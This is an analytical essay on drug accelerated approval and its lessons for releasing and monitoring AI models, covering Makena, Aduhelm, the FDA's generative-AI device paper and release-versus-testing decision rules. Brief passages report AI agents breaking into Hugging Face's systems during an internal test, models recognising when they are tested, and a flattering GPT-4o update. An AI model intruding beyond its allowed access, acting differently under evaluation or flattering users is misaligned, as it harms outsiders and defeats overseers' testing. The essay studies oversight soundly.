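| Ronnebaum | Indications approved 1992–2025, without vaccines, blood products, or gene and cell therapies | 60% verified, 26% pending, 14% withdrawn |
| Ronnebaum | Verified indications only | Median time to full approval: 45.9 months (1992–2014), 33.6 months (2015–2025) |
| HHS OIG | 278 applications approved 1992–2021, as of May 2022 | 104 had unfinished trials, and 35 of these were behind schedule |
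| Tibau and colleagues | 102 cancer indications approved 1992–2022 and converted by August 2024 | Median time to full approval: 2.78 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, 5.59 years if not |
| Dardouri and DiStefano | Requirements due before 31 December 2025 | 24 overdue, by a median of about 4.6 months |

The fall from 45.9 to 33.6 months probably overstates the improvement. A drug approved in 2023 can count towards the later figure only if its company finished the work by the end of 2025, so the figure leaves out slower cases. Ronnebaum reports that companies with drugs approved between 2021 and 2025 expect to take a median of 47.4 months to complete their trials. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) also found faster decisions on cancer drugs. The median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2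 years for 2014–2024, but recently approved drugs could still be withdrawn after longer delays.

The wait was about half as long when the confirmatory trial started early. Some of this difference may be due to the drugs themselves, because Tibau and colleagues found that those with little benefit or serious safety warnings also took longer. But there is good reason to think an early start helps, because once patients can get a drug from their doctor, fewer of them volunteer for a trial that might give them something else.

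A drug's benefit can also be verified without evidence that patients live longer or have a better quality of life. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials in the cancer study showed that patients lived longer. Of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life, 14 found an improvement.

Regulators expect some early approvals to turn out badly, so withdrawals do not necessarily mean that the pathway has failed. Long delays in confirmatory trials are harder to defend. Four of the applications that HHS OIG examined had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

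### Makena: a failed trial and a slow withdrawal

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women* reports that 36.3 per cent of the women given the drug in the original trial gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 per cent of those given a placebo. The trial was neither large enough nor designed to establish whether the babies were healthier. The FDA judged that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies, and required a second trial to check.

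That trial was nearly four times as large. Witten (2023) explains in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* that the trial measured both births before 35 weeks and a combined index of illness and death among newborns. Makena had no statistically significant effect on either. The drug's apparent effect on early births had failed to reappear, so the problem was not only that early births were a poor guide to the babies' health.

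The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena on 5 October 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later, but the FDA did not agree until August 2021 and did not hold the hearing until October 2022. The manufacturer argued that the second trial had recruited mostly outside the United States, among women at lower risk. FDA staff found that these differences did not explain the trial's result. The advisory committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit to newborns, which the manufacturer conceded, and then 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena reduced early births.

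The FDA (2023) withdrew approval of Makena and eight generic applications on 6 April 2023, 30 months after the proposal to do so and more than 12 years after Makena was approved. Even then, some doctors had supplies, and pharmacists could legally prepare the active ingredient under certain conditions, according to the FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*. The regulator already had the evidence when the last 30 months began, but it had to spend that time making its case while sales remained legal.

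### Aduhelm: a confirmatory trial that never finished

Aduhelm (aducanumab) removes plaques of the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail, but announced months later that one had succeeded at the high dose. Heidebrink and Paulson (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, report that patients on that dose declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial found no significant benefit.

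In November 2020, outside advisers voted overwhelmingly that the evidence for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was insufficient. *A review of public comments* reports that they did not discuss whether removing plaque was an acceptable surrogate for clinical benefit, because a senior FDA official had indicated that the agency was not considering accelerated approval. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval based on plaque removal and gave Biogen nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. Three of the advisers resigned after the decision. Scans had shown brain swelling in 35 per cent of high-dose patients, and about a quarter of those with swelling had symptoms.

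Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. Several hospital systems refused to offer it, and in April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies, so few people took it. In January 2024 Biogen abandoned Aduhelm and its confirmatory trial without learning whether the drug worked. AJMC (2024) reports that the company had failed to find outside funding and had considered how far the field would advance before the results arrived.

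Researchers still disagree about whether amyloid reduction is a good surrogate. Heidebrink and Paulson point out that amyloid fell in Biogen's unsuccessful trial and in trials of another drug, gantenerumab, but patients did not benefit. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* argues that later trials support its use. One of the drugs it considers, lecanemab, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval six months later, after patients taking it declined more slowly in a confirmatory trial. The surrogate may therefore have some value, but the FDA used it to approve Aduhelm when direct evidence about patients was already available and unconvincing.

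The inspector general later looked for similar problems in 24 drugs. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identifies three drugs with such problems. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two have since left the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late.

### What Congress changed in 2022

After the Aduhelm controversy, Congress gave the FDA more control over what happens after approval. The agency can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug goes on sale. Under FDA guidance, a trial normally counts as under way only if it has a realistic completion date, is making progress towards it and has started enrolling patients. Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw a drug through a faster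 procedure.

Companies have contested only three withdrawals. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that withdrawing Avastin's breast cancer approval took 11 months and withdrawing Makena took 30, both under the old rules. Withdrawing Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, took seven months under the new ones. Three cases are too few to measure the law's effect, particularly since Avastin's withdrawal was also fairly quick. The FDA had also become more active before the law passed. In most cases, companies withdraw their drugs voluntarily when the agency asks, probably partly because it can force them to.

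The requirement to start confirmatory trials early has exceptions. In September 2025 the FDA approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, and let the company wait until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients in a confirmatory trial. Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, which suggests that delays remain common, though most were short.

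### Whether a general-purpose model meets the same conditions

Accelerated approval works only if the regulator knows what the product is, how to measure its effects and roughly who is using it. The company must also pay for a study, and the regulator must be able to end sales if the study fails. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether FDA-style approval, in which a company must test a product before a regulator decides whether to allow it, could apply to frontier AI. Much of its analysis also applies to accelerated approval.

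A drug is usually a specific molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. A model has no fixed form, because other people can modify it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this makes it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new product and whether evidence about one system applies to another. The nearest equivalent to a molecule would be a model version with fixed settings, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted only five days.

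Drug regulators also know which harms to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, for example, and can estimate how often a drug causes it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet assign probabilities to many of the harms from frontier AI, and expect that nobody has imagined some of them. They compare testers who look only for familiar dangers to the regulators whose stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Some AI harms are easier to measure than others, though. Researchers can already ask users about dependence on AI and compare the answers between groups, but they have no similar measure for the chance of a catastrophe.

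A drug's exposed population is relatively easy to estimate because the approved use defines who should take it. Dardouri and DiStefano estimate that about 334 Americans were eligible for one treatment for a rare cancer, and up to 36,500 for a lung cancer drug. The developer of a hosted model can count accounts and conversations more precisely, but often doesn't know a user's age or health. The developer of an open-weight model may not even know how many people use it.

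Drug companies have a strong reason to fund confirmatory trials because they want full approval, yet many required studies run late. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments five years later. They also describe how a drug company wants a good reputation with the FDA because it will need approval for its next product, an incentive that could carry over to AI. AI developers release new models much more often, so if each one needed approval, a developer that neglected a promised study could soon face the consequences.

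The power to withdraw a model depends on whether its developer hosts it. Shutting down a hosted model can be faster than clearing a drug from pharmacies, but nobody can recall published weights. Drug regulators also have help from doctors, who decide what to prescribe, and insurers, who decide what to pay for. Medicare did more than the FDA to limit the use of Aduhelm. Most people use chatbots without any comparable group deciding whether they should have access. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators might detect new models being developed by tracking the computing power needed to train them, but that cheaper training and laboratories in other countries could make this harder.

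They conclude that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI may not exist yet but could develop. The US began regulating drugs in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove most medicines after they went on sale, and added review before sale only in the 1930s.

### Uncertain benefit and uncertain safety

Accelerated approval mainly lets companies postpone proof that a drug helps. HHS OIG states that they must still meet the FDA's usual safety standards before approval. A surrogate endpoint cannot replace safety testing, because a drug that shrinks a tumour may still damage the heart. A developer that tested a model for dangerous abilities only after releasing it would be postponing safety testing that a drug company must do before approval.

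Unlike the makers of drugs with accelerated approval, chatbot developers generally don't have to prove that their products benefit anyone. When Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and others, all rejected approving drugs on safety evidence alone. One of their reasons was that companies would then have little incentive to find out whether the drugs worked. The developer of a chatbot sold for emotional support could likewise have little incentive to find out whether it helps.

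In practice, the pathway adds some uncertainty about safety because the early trials are small. The trials behind the cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied had a median of 143 patients. By the rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of 143 patients could still affect about 2 per cent of people who take the drug. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, received accelerated approval in 2023, and several patients later died of acute liver failure.

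Patients may reasonably accept this uncertainty because they are gravely ill and have few other treatments. For someone with a fatal cancer, waiting five years for better evidence may mean dying before it arrives. The patient who takes the risk also stands to benefit, and can discuss it with a doctor beforehand. A person who asks a chatbot for help with homework gives up much less by waiting for a safer version. Others may bear the risk without benefiting, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

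### What an AI version could look like

Several organisations and researchers have proposed licensing AI on the FDA's model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, suggested to Congress an FDA-like system for weighing the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Carpenter and Ezell cite these proposals but don't propose an accelerated route. The most promising version of such a route would probably combine a limited release, a study agreed in advance and a permission that expires automatically.

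Suppose a developer wants to give its chatbot a warmer personality, which might relieve loneliness or make users dependent. The developer would first run all its usual safety tests, including tests with users in crisis. A regulator would then allow it to offer the new personality to a limited number of consenting adults for 12 months. Before the release, the developer and regulator would agree on what to measure, how many people to follow and what result would count as failure. The developer would randomly assign volunteers to the old or new personality, and independent researchers would ask them about dependence and their lives outside the app.

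Such a study could be much faster than most drug trials. Researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in social satisfaction, would require about 400 people per group. A difference a quarter of that size would require about 6,400. The developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many quickly and assign the personality by changing a setting. Keeping volunteers for a year would be harder, since well over half of the Character.AI users in the earlier survey did not return for the follow-up.

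The regulator should also insist that the study measure outcomes in users' lives, even if ratings of the chatbot's replies are enough to justify the limited release. Such ratings are surrogate endpoints, whether they come from users or clinicians. Users' ratings favoured the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

Automatic expiry would address the delay in the Makena case. If the developer had not produced an acceptable result after 12 months, it would have to stop offering the new personality, and the regulator would not need to win a hearing first. Any delay would then cost the developer money, whereas Makena's manufacturer could keep selling the drug during the dispute.

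### Where the comparison breaks down

A study of this kind works only for harms that are common enough to count and limited enough to tolerate. Suppose a serious harm normally affects one user in 100,000 during the study, and the new model doubles the rate. By the same standard, researchers would need about 2.4 million people in each group to detect the increase. For a biological attack, a confirmatory trial would mean waiting for one to happen, and limiting the number of users wouldn't limit the number of victims. Carpenter and Ezell likewise warn that if regulators learn by experiment, the most severe risks could materialise before the rules address them.

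Models may also change too fast for the results to be useful. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about 21 months, but even recent drugs took a median of 33.6 months to receive full approval. Restarting the study with every update might keep it from ever finishing, but without restarts the results could describe a product that no longer existed. It would be better to study a design feature, such as flattery or memory between conversations, and repeat the study only when an update substantially changed that feature.

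European experience suggests that an expiry date achieves little if regulators keep extending it. In *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) followed 26 cancer medicines. By March 2025, 10 had full authorisation, two had left the market and 14 were still conditional. The estimated median time to a final outcome was 4.46 years, even though conditional authorisations come up for renewal every year. Regulators do sometimes refuse, and one of the two withdrawals, of the myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin, followed a recommendation not to renew.

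Extensions are tempting partly because people come to rely on the product. After the FDA demanded a halt to shipments of Elevidys, patients and parents campaigned to restore access, and the agency relented for children who could still walk. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after similar protests, although its users were not facing a fatal disease. A small release with an end date announced at the start would leave fewer people attached to a product that might be withdrawn. Some users could still switch to an open-weight model with a similar personality, which no regulator could withdraw.

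## When evidence after release can replace testing before it

Accelerated approval lets drug companies postpone part of the proof that a drug works. In August 2026, the FDA raised the possibility of a similar trade for medical devices that use generative AI, such as a chatbot that tells patients how to adjust their insulin. In a discussion paper, the agency asked whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in exchange for "greater reliance on postmarket monitoring" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026, and Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). It has not decided. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page for the paper, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether existing law would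 allow its ideas.

### What the FDA is considering

Arnold & Porter's law firm summary *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices are hard to test because they accept open-ended questions, give varying answers, and can change when someone updates the model, its instructions or the documents it searches. The FDA may therefore ask for more evidence for riskier devices, judging risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A device that only gives information would count as low risk if it suggested hydrocortisone for poison ivy, but high risk if it advised someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital.

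Neither measure directly records how soon someone would notice a wrong answer, which matters a great deal if monitoring replaces testing. The FDA comes closest to addressing this when it suggests that devices for patients may be riskier than devices for doctors, because patients are less able to judge the answers.

Before a device went on sale, its manufacturer would run benchmark tests on the finished product and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA describes three ways to monitor it afterwards:

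- The manufacturer repeats the benchmark tests periodically and compares the results with the original thresholds.
- Independent clinicians review a sample of real questions and answers.
- The manufacturer monitors for drift, a decline in performance over time.

Repeating the benchmark could reveal that a supplier had changed the underlying model without telling the manufacturer, but it would miss any type of question the original benchmark left out. Clinicians reading real conversations could find an unexpected fault if they read enough of them. Suppose a device has 100,000 conversations a month and gives a harmful answer in one of every 10,000. Clinicians who read 500 at random each month would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a harmful answer in any month, so they would take 20 months on average to find the first. By then about 200 patients would have received one. Software could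 pick out suspicious conversations for the clinicians to read first, and the FDA asks whether automated agents could do some of the supervision.

Manufacturers would be responsible for the monitoring, though hospitals, clinicians and insurers might help, according to MedTech Dive. Many manufacturers will build on another company's model, so the FDA also asks how they should detect changes to it. One idea is a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer describes the model to the FDA and agrees to give notice of updates. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

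### How companies and patients responded

By early November, the agency had received more than 500 comments with widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported using the two measures of risk to guide testing and monitoring, but opposed letting them determine a device's legal classification. It also asked for objective criteria with worked examples so that reviewers would treat similar devices alike.

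Innolitics, a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA review, makes the strongest case for replacing testing before release with monitoring after it. It argues that a premarket study covers only one version of a device in one group of patients, while monitoring keeps producing evidence. It also argues that such a study can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Innolitics's clients would benefit from lighter testing, but the first argument is sound for a product that changes every few months.

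Companies may welcome less testing more readily than more monitoring. When the FDA consulted in 2025 on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, while device companies opposed new requirements, MedTech Dive reported. Less testing may also be easier to introduce legally than more monitoring. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) judges that the premarket ideas fit existing processes but that the FDA may need new powers for the postmarket ones. If the agency relaxed testing first, it might not be able to enforce the monitoring meant to compensate.

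Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed the device centre to authorise a product with unanswered questions about its effectiveness and rely on later data to settle them. In her experience, the centre has been reluctant to do so. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Separately, a Senate discussion draft, open for comment until 1 December, would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

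### Approval, withdrawal and liability in economic theory

Steven Shavell's economics paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares safety rules, which apply before anyone is hurt, with lawsuits, which follow the harm. Lawsuits have an advantage when companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, and they cost less to administer because courts act only when something goes wrong. Safety rules have an advantage when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when its victims would be unlikely to sue successfully.

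Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability. But a company worth $10 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage stands to lose only a tenth of that amount, and a company loses nothing if nobody can trace the harm to it. Liability is therefore a reasonable incentive to prevent harms that can be traced to a developer and that the developer can pay for, but a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes.

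*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) treats approval and withdrawal as parts of one problem. In its model, people gather evidence before introducing an activity, keep learning while it continues, and withdraw it if enough evidence against it accumulates. Quick, reliable withdrawal limits the harm from a mistaken approval, so a regulator who can count on it needs less evidence at the start. A regulator who needs 30 months to remove a drug that failed its trial, as the FDA did with Makena, should require more evidence before approval.

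Some steps cannot be reversed at all. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher use the example of developing wild land. People who preserve the land can still develop it later, whereas development is permanent. If they expect to learn more, they should count the loss of that choice against developing now, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. Suppose publishing is worth 100 units more than hosting the model if it is safe and 300 units less if it is not, with an 80 per cent chance that it is safe. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 units, so it looks worthwhile. But if the developer could first host the model for a year, at a loss of 15 units, and learn for certain whether it was safe, it would publish only a safe model, for an expected value of 0.8 × 100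 − 15, or 65 units. Waiting is better only because of what the developer learns. If it learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth 5 units, less than publishing now.

### A rule for choosing between release and more testing

In a simpler version of this choice, a developer with a hosted model can release it now or test it for T more days. Let q be the chance that the model has a serious fault, d the chance that testing would find the fault if it exists, and B the daily benefit of having the model in use. Let K be the total harm the fault would do after release, including any harm that continues after a correction.

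If the developer releases at once, the expected harm is q × K. If it tests first, it loses a benefit of B × T, and the fault slips through with probability 1 − d, so the expected harm is q × (1 − d) × K. Releasing at once is better when:

q × K < B × T + q × (1 − d) × K

which simplifies to:

q × d × K < B × T

The left side is the harm that testing would be expected to prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost by waiting. The cost of the testing itself would also go on the right side. The rule assumes that the developer can fix any fault it finds at no cost, and that benefits and harms can be expressed in the same units.

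Suppose an online shop that handles a million orders a day wants to update its ordering assistant. A fault in the update would overcharge one customer in 1,000 by $50 until somebody corrected it four days later. K is then $200,000, even if nobody gets a refund. With q at 20 per cent and d at 70 per cent, testing would prevent an expected $28,000 of harm. If the update is worth $100,000 a day, a 30-day test would cost $3 million, so the shop should release at once. But even though the harm is reversible, a test that took less than about seven hours would still be worth running if it were equally good at finding the fault.

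Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model has this fault, and if it does, the expected damage is $100 billion, because nobody can recall the weights. The model would produce $1 million of benefit a day for two years, until newer models replaced it. A proper test would take 180 days. The table gives the expected benefit minus the expected harm for three choices. All the figures are invented.

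| Choice | Testing finds the fault 50% of the time | Testing finds the fault 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | −$270 million | −$270 million |
| Test for 180 days, repair any fault found, then publish | +$50 million | −$350 million |
| Do not publish | 0 | 0 |

With the better test, testing first is the best choice. With the worse one, testing would prevent only $100 million of expected harm at a cost of $180 million, so the rule favours publishing at once. But publishing would still do more harm than good, because a weak test makes waiting less useful without making the model safer. The rule doesn't account for this because it compares publishing at once only with testing first, and not with keeping the weights private. If tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable, that may be a reason to keep the weights private until somebody invents a better test, but it doesn't show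 that developers should release without testing.

The result also depends heavily on q, the chance of the fault. If q were 1 in 1,000, publishing at once would be worth $630 million, more than either alternative. Much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk is over numbers like q. The formula cannot resolve that disagreement, but it shows how much a decision to publish relies on a low estimate.

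### Learning from a limited release

Developers can also use staged access, offering a model to a small group first and expanding the group if nothing goes wrong. If the shop gave its update to 1 per cent of customers, the fault would overcharge ten people a day instead of 1,000, and some of them would probably still complain within days. Staged access works much less well for rare faults. A fault that affects one order in 100 million would appear about once every 100 days across the whole shop, but only once in 27 years among 1 per cent of its customers.

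Limiting release to a small group also gives little protection when one user can harm many outsiders. Who gets access then matters more than how many people do, and developers have had difficulty controlling who gets it, as the quick return of the banned virology platform showed. The single misuse of Fable and Mythos in Anthropic's September report does not settle whether limited access works.

Restrictions on customers also leave out the developer's own use. A cautious public release could not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's internal test.

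Containment limits what a model can do rather than who can use it. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc that uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. A fault in the language model should have fewer ways to affect the patient's treatment than in a device that made its own decisions. Innolitics contrasts this design with an autonomous AI physician. The drawback is that the device can do only what its designers planned.

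The FDA also mentions shadow deployment, in which a device processes real cases as they arrive but nobody uses its answers to treat patients. This is perhaps the most attractive compromise because it tests the device on real cases without exposing patients to its mistakes. It works better for a system that reads scans than for one that holds conversations. A patient's second question depends on the first answer, so testers cannot learn where a long conversation would lead if patients never see the chatbot's answers. They also cannot learn about emotional dependence, which develops only if people use the product.

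### What developers can learn only from use

Supporters of early release argue that some evidence does not exist until people use a model. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means using experience with each released model to prepare for the next. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments need to monitor AI systems in use because tests cannot fully predict their effects. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which strengthens the case.

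These are strong arguments for monitoring, but they do not show that a model needs to be released to the whole public at the start. A smaller release would bring many of the benefits, and developers could have tested for flattery, or run long test conversations about suicide, without releasing anything. Experience with one model helps with the next only if the two fail in similar ways. A weak model that cannot help with a biological weapon provides little evidence about how a stronger one would behave.

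Learning from use also depends on competent monitoring, and the methods for it are "nascent", according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. The report draws on three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards, often did not know what to measure, and had no clear plan for responding to anomalies. Model developers may not know how their business customers use a model, and those customers may know little about how it works. Privacy rules can prevent the two from sharing logs. Participants also worried that incident monitoring depends too much on press coverage.

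The NIST report collects opinions and does not measure how many faults monitoring misses. Some of its complaints may be out of date, since the workshops took place more than a year before the FDA's paper. But its finding that good monitoring depends on the particular use helps explain where the FDA's exchange is most likely to work. The manufacturer of a device that adjusts insulin can compare the device's advice with medical guidelines and the patient's blood sugar, while the developer of a general chatbot has no such standard for most conversations.

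### Who takes the risk and who acts on the evidence

The decision rule adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses can reach a different answer. In the example of the published weights, suppose the developer received all the benefits but had to pay for only 10 per cent of any damage. Publishing at once would earn it an expected $630 million, compared with $500 million if it ran the better test first. It would therefore publish, even though society as a whole would expect to lose $270 million. This example illustrates Shavell's argument for regulation, which applies to any harm that falls mainly on people outside the company. Regulators should want more evidence before release where the people at risk have no say, as when a hospital adopts an AI device without telling its patients.

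The rule also depends on someone correcting the fault once it is discovered. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Better detection does not reduce K if staff misjudge the warning, or if the company earns money while it argues about what the evidence means. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. They also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. Attorney Kayla Cristales told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on companies to report how their devices change.

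A regulator could reduce this problem by agreeing the trigger for a suspension before release. For example, independent clinicians might read 10,000 random conversations a month, and the manufacturer would have to suspend the device if they found two or more dangerous answers. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a level the regulator had decided to tolerate, the rule would trigger a mistaken suspension in only about 0.5 per cent of months, or about once in 18 years. If the rate rose to 1 in 2,000, the rule would trigger a suspension within a month about 96 per cent of the time. The manufacturer could still dispute the finding, but the device would be off the market while it did so.
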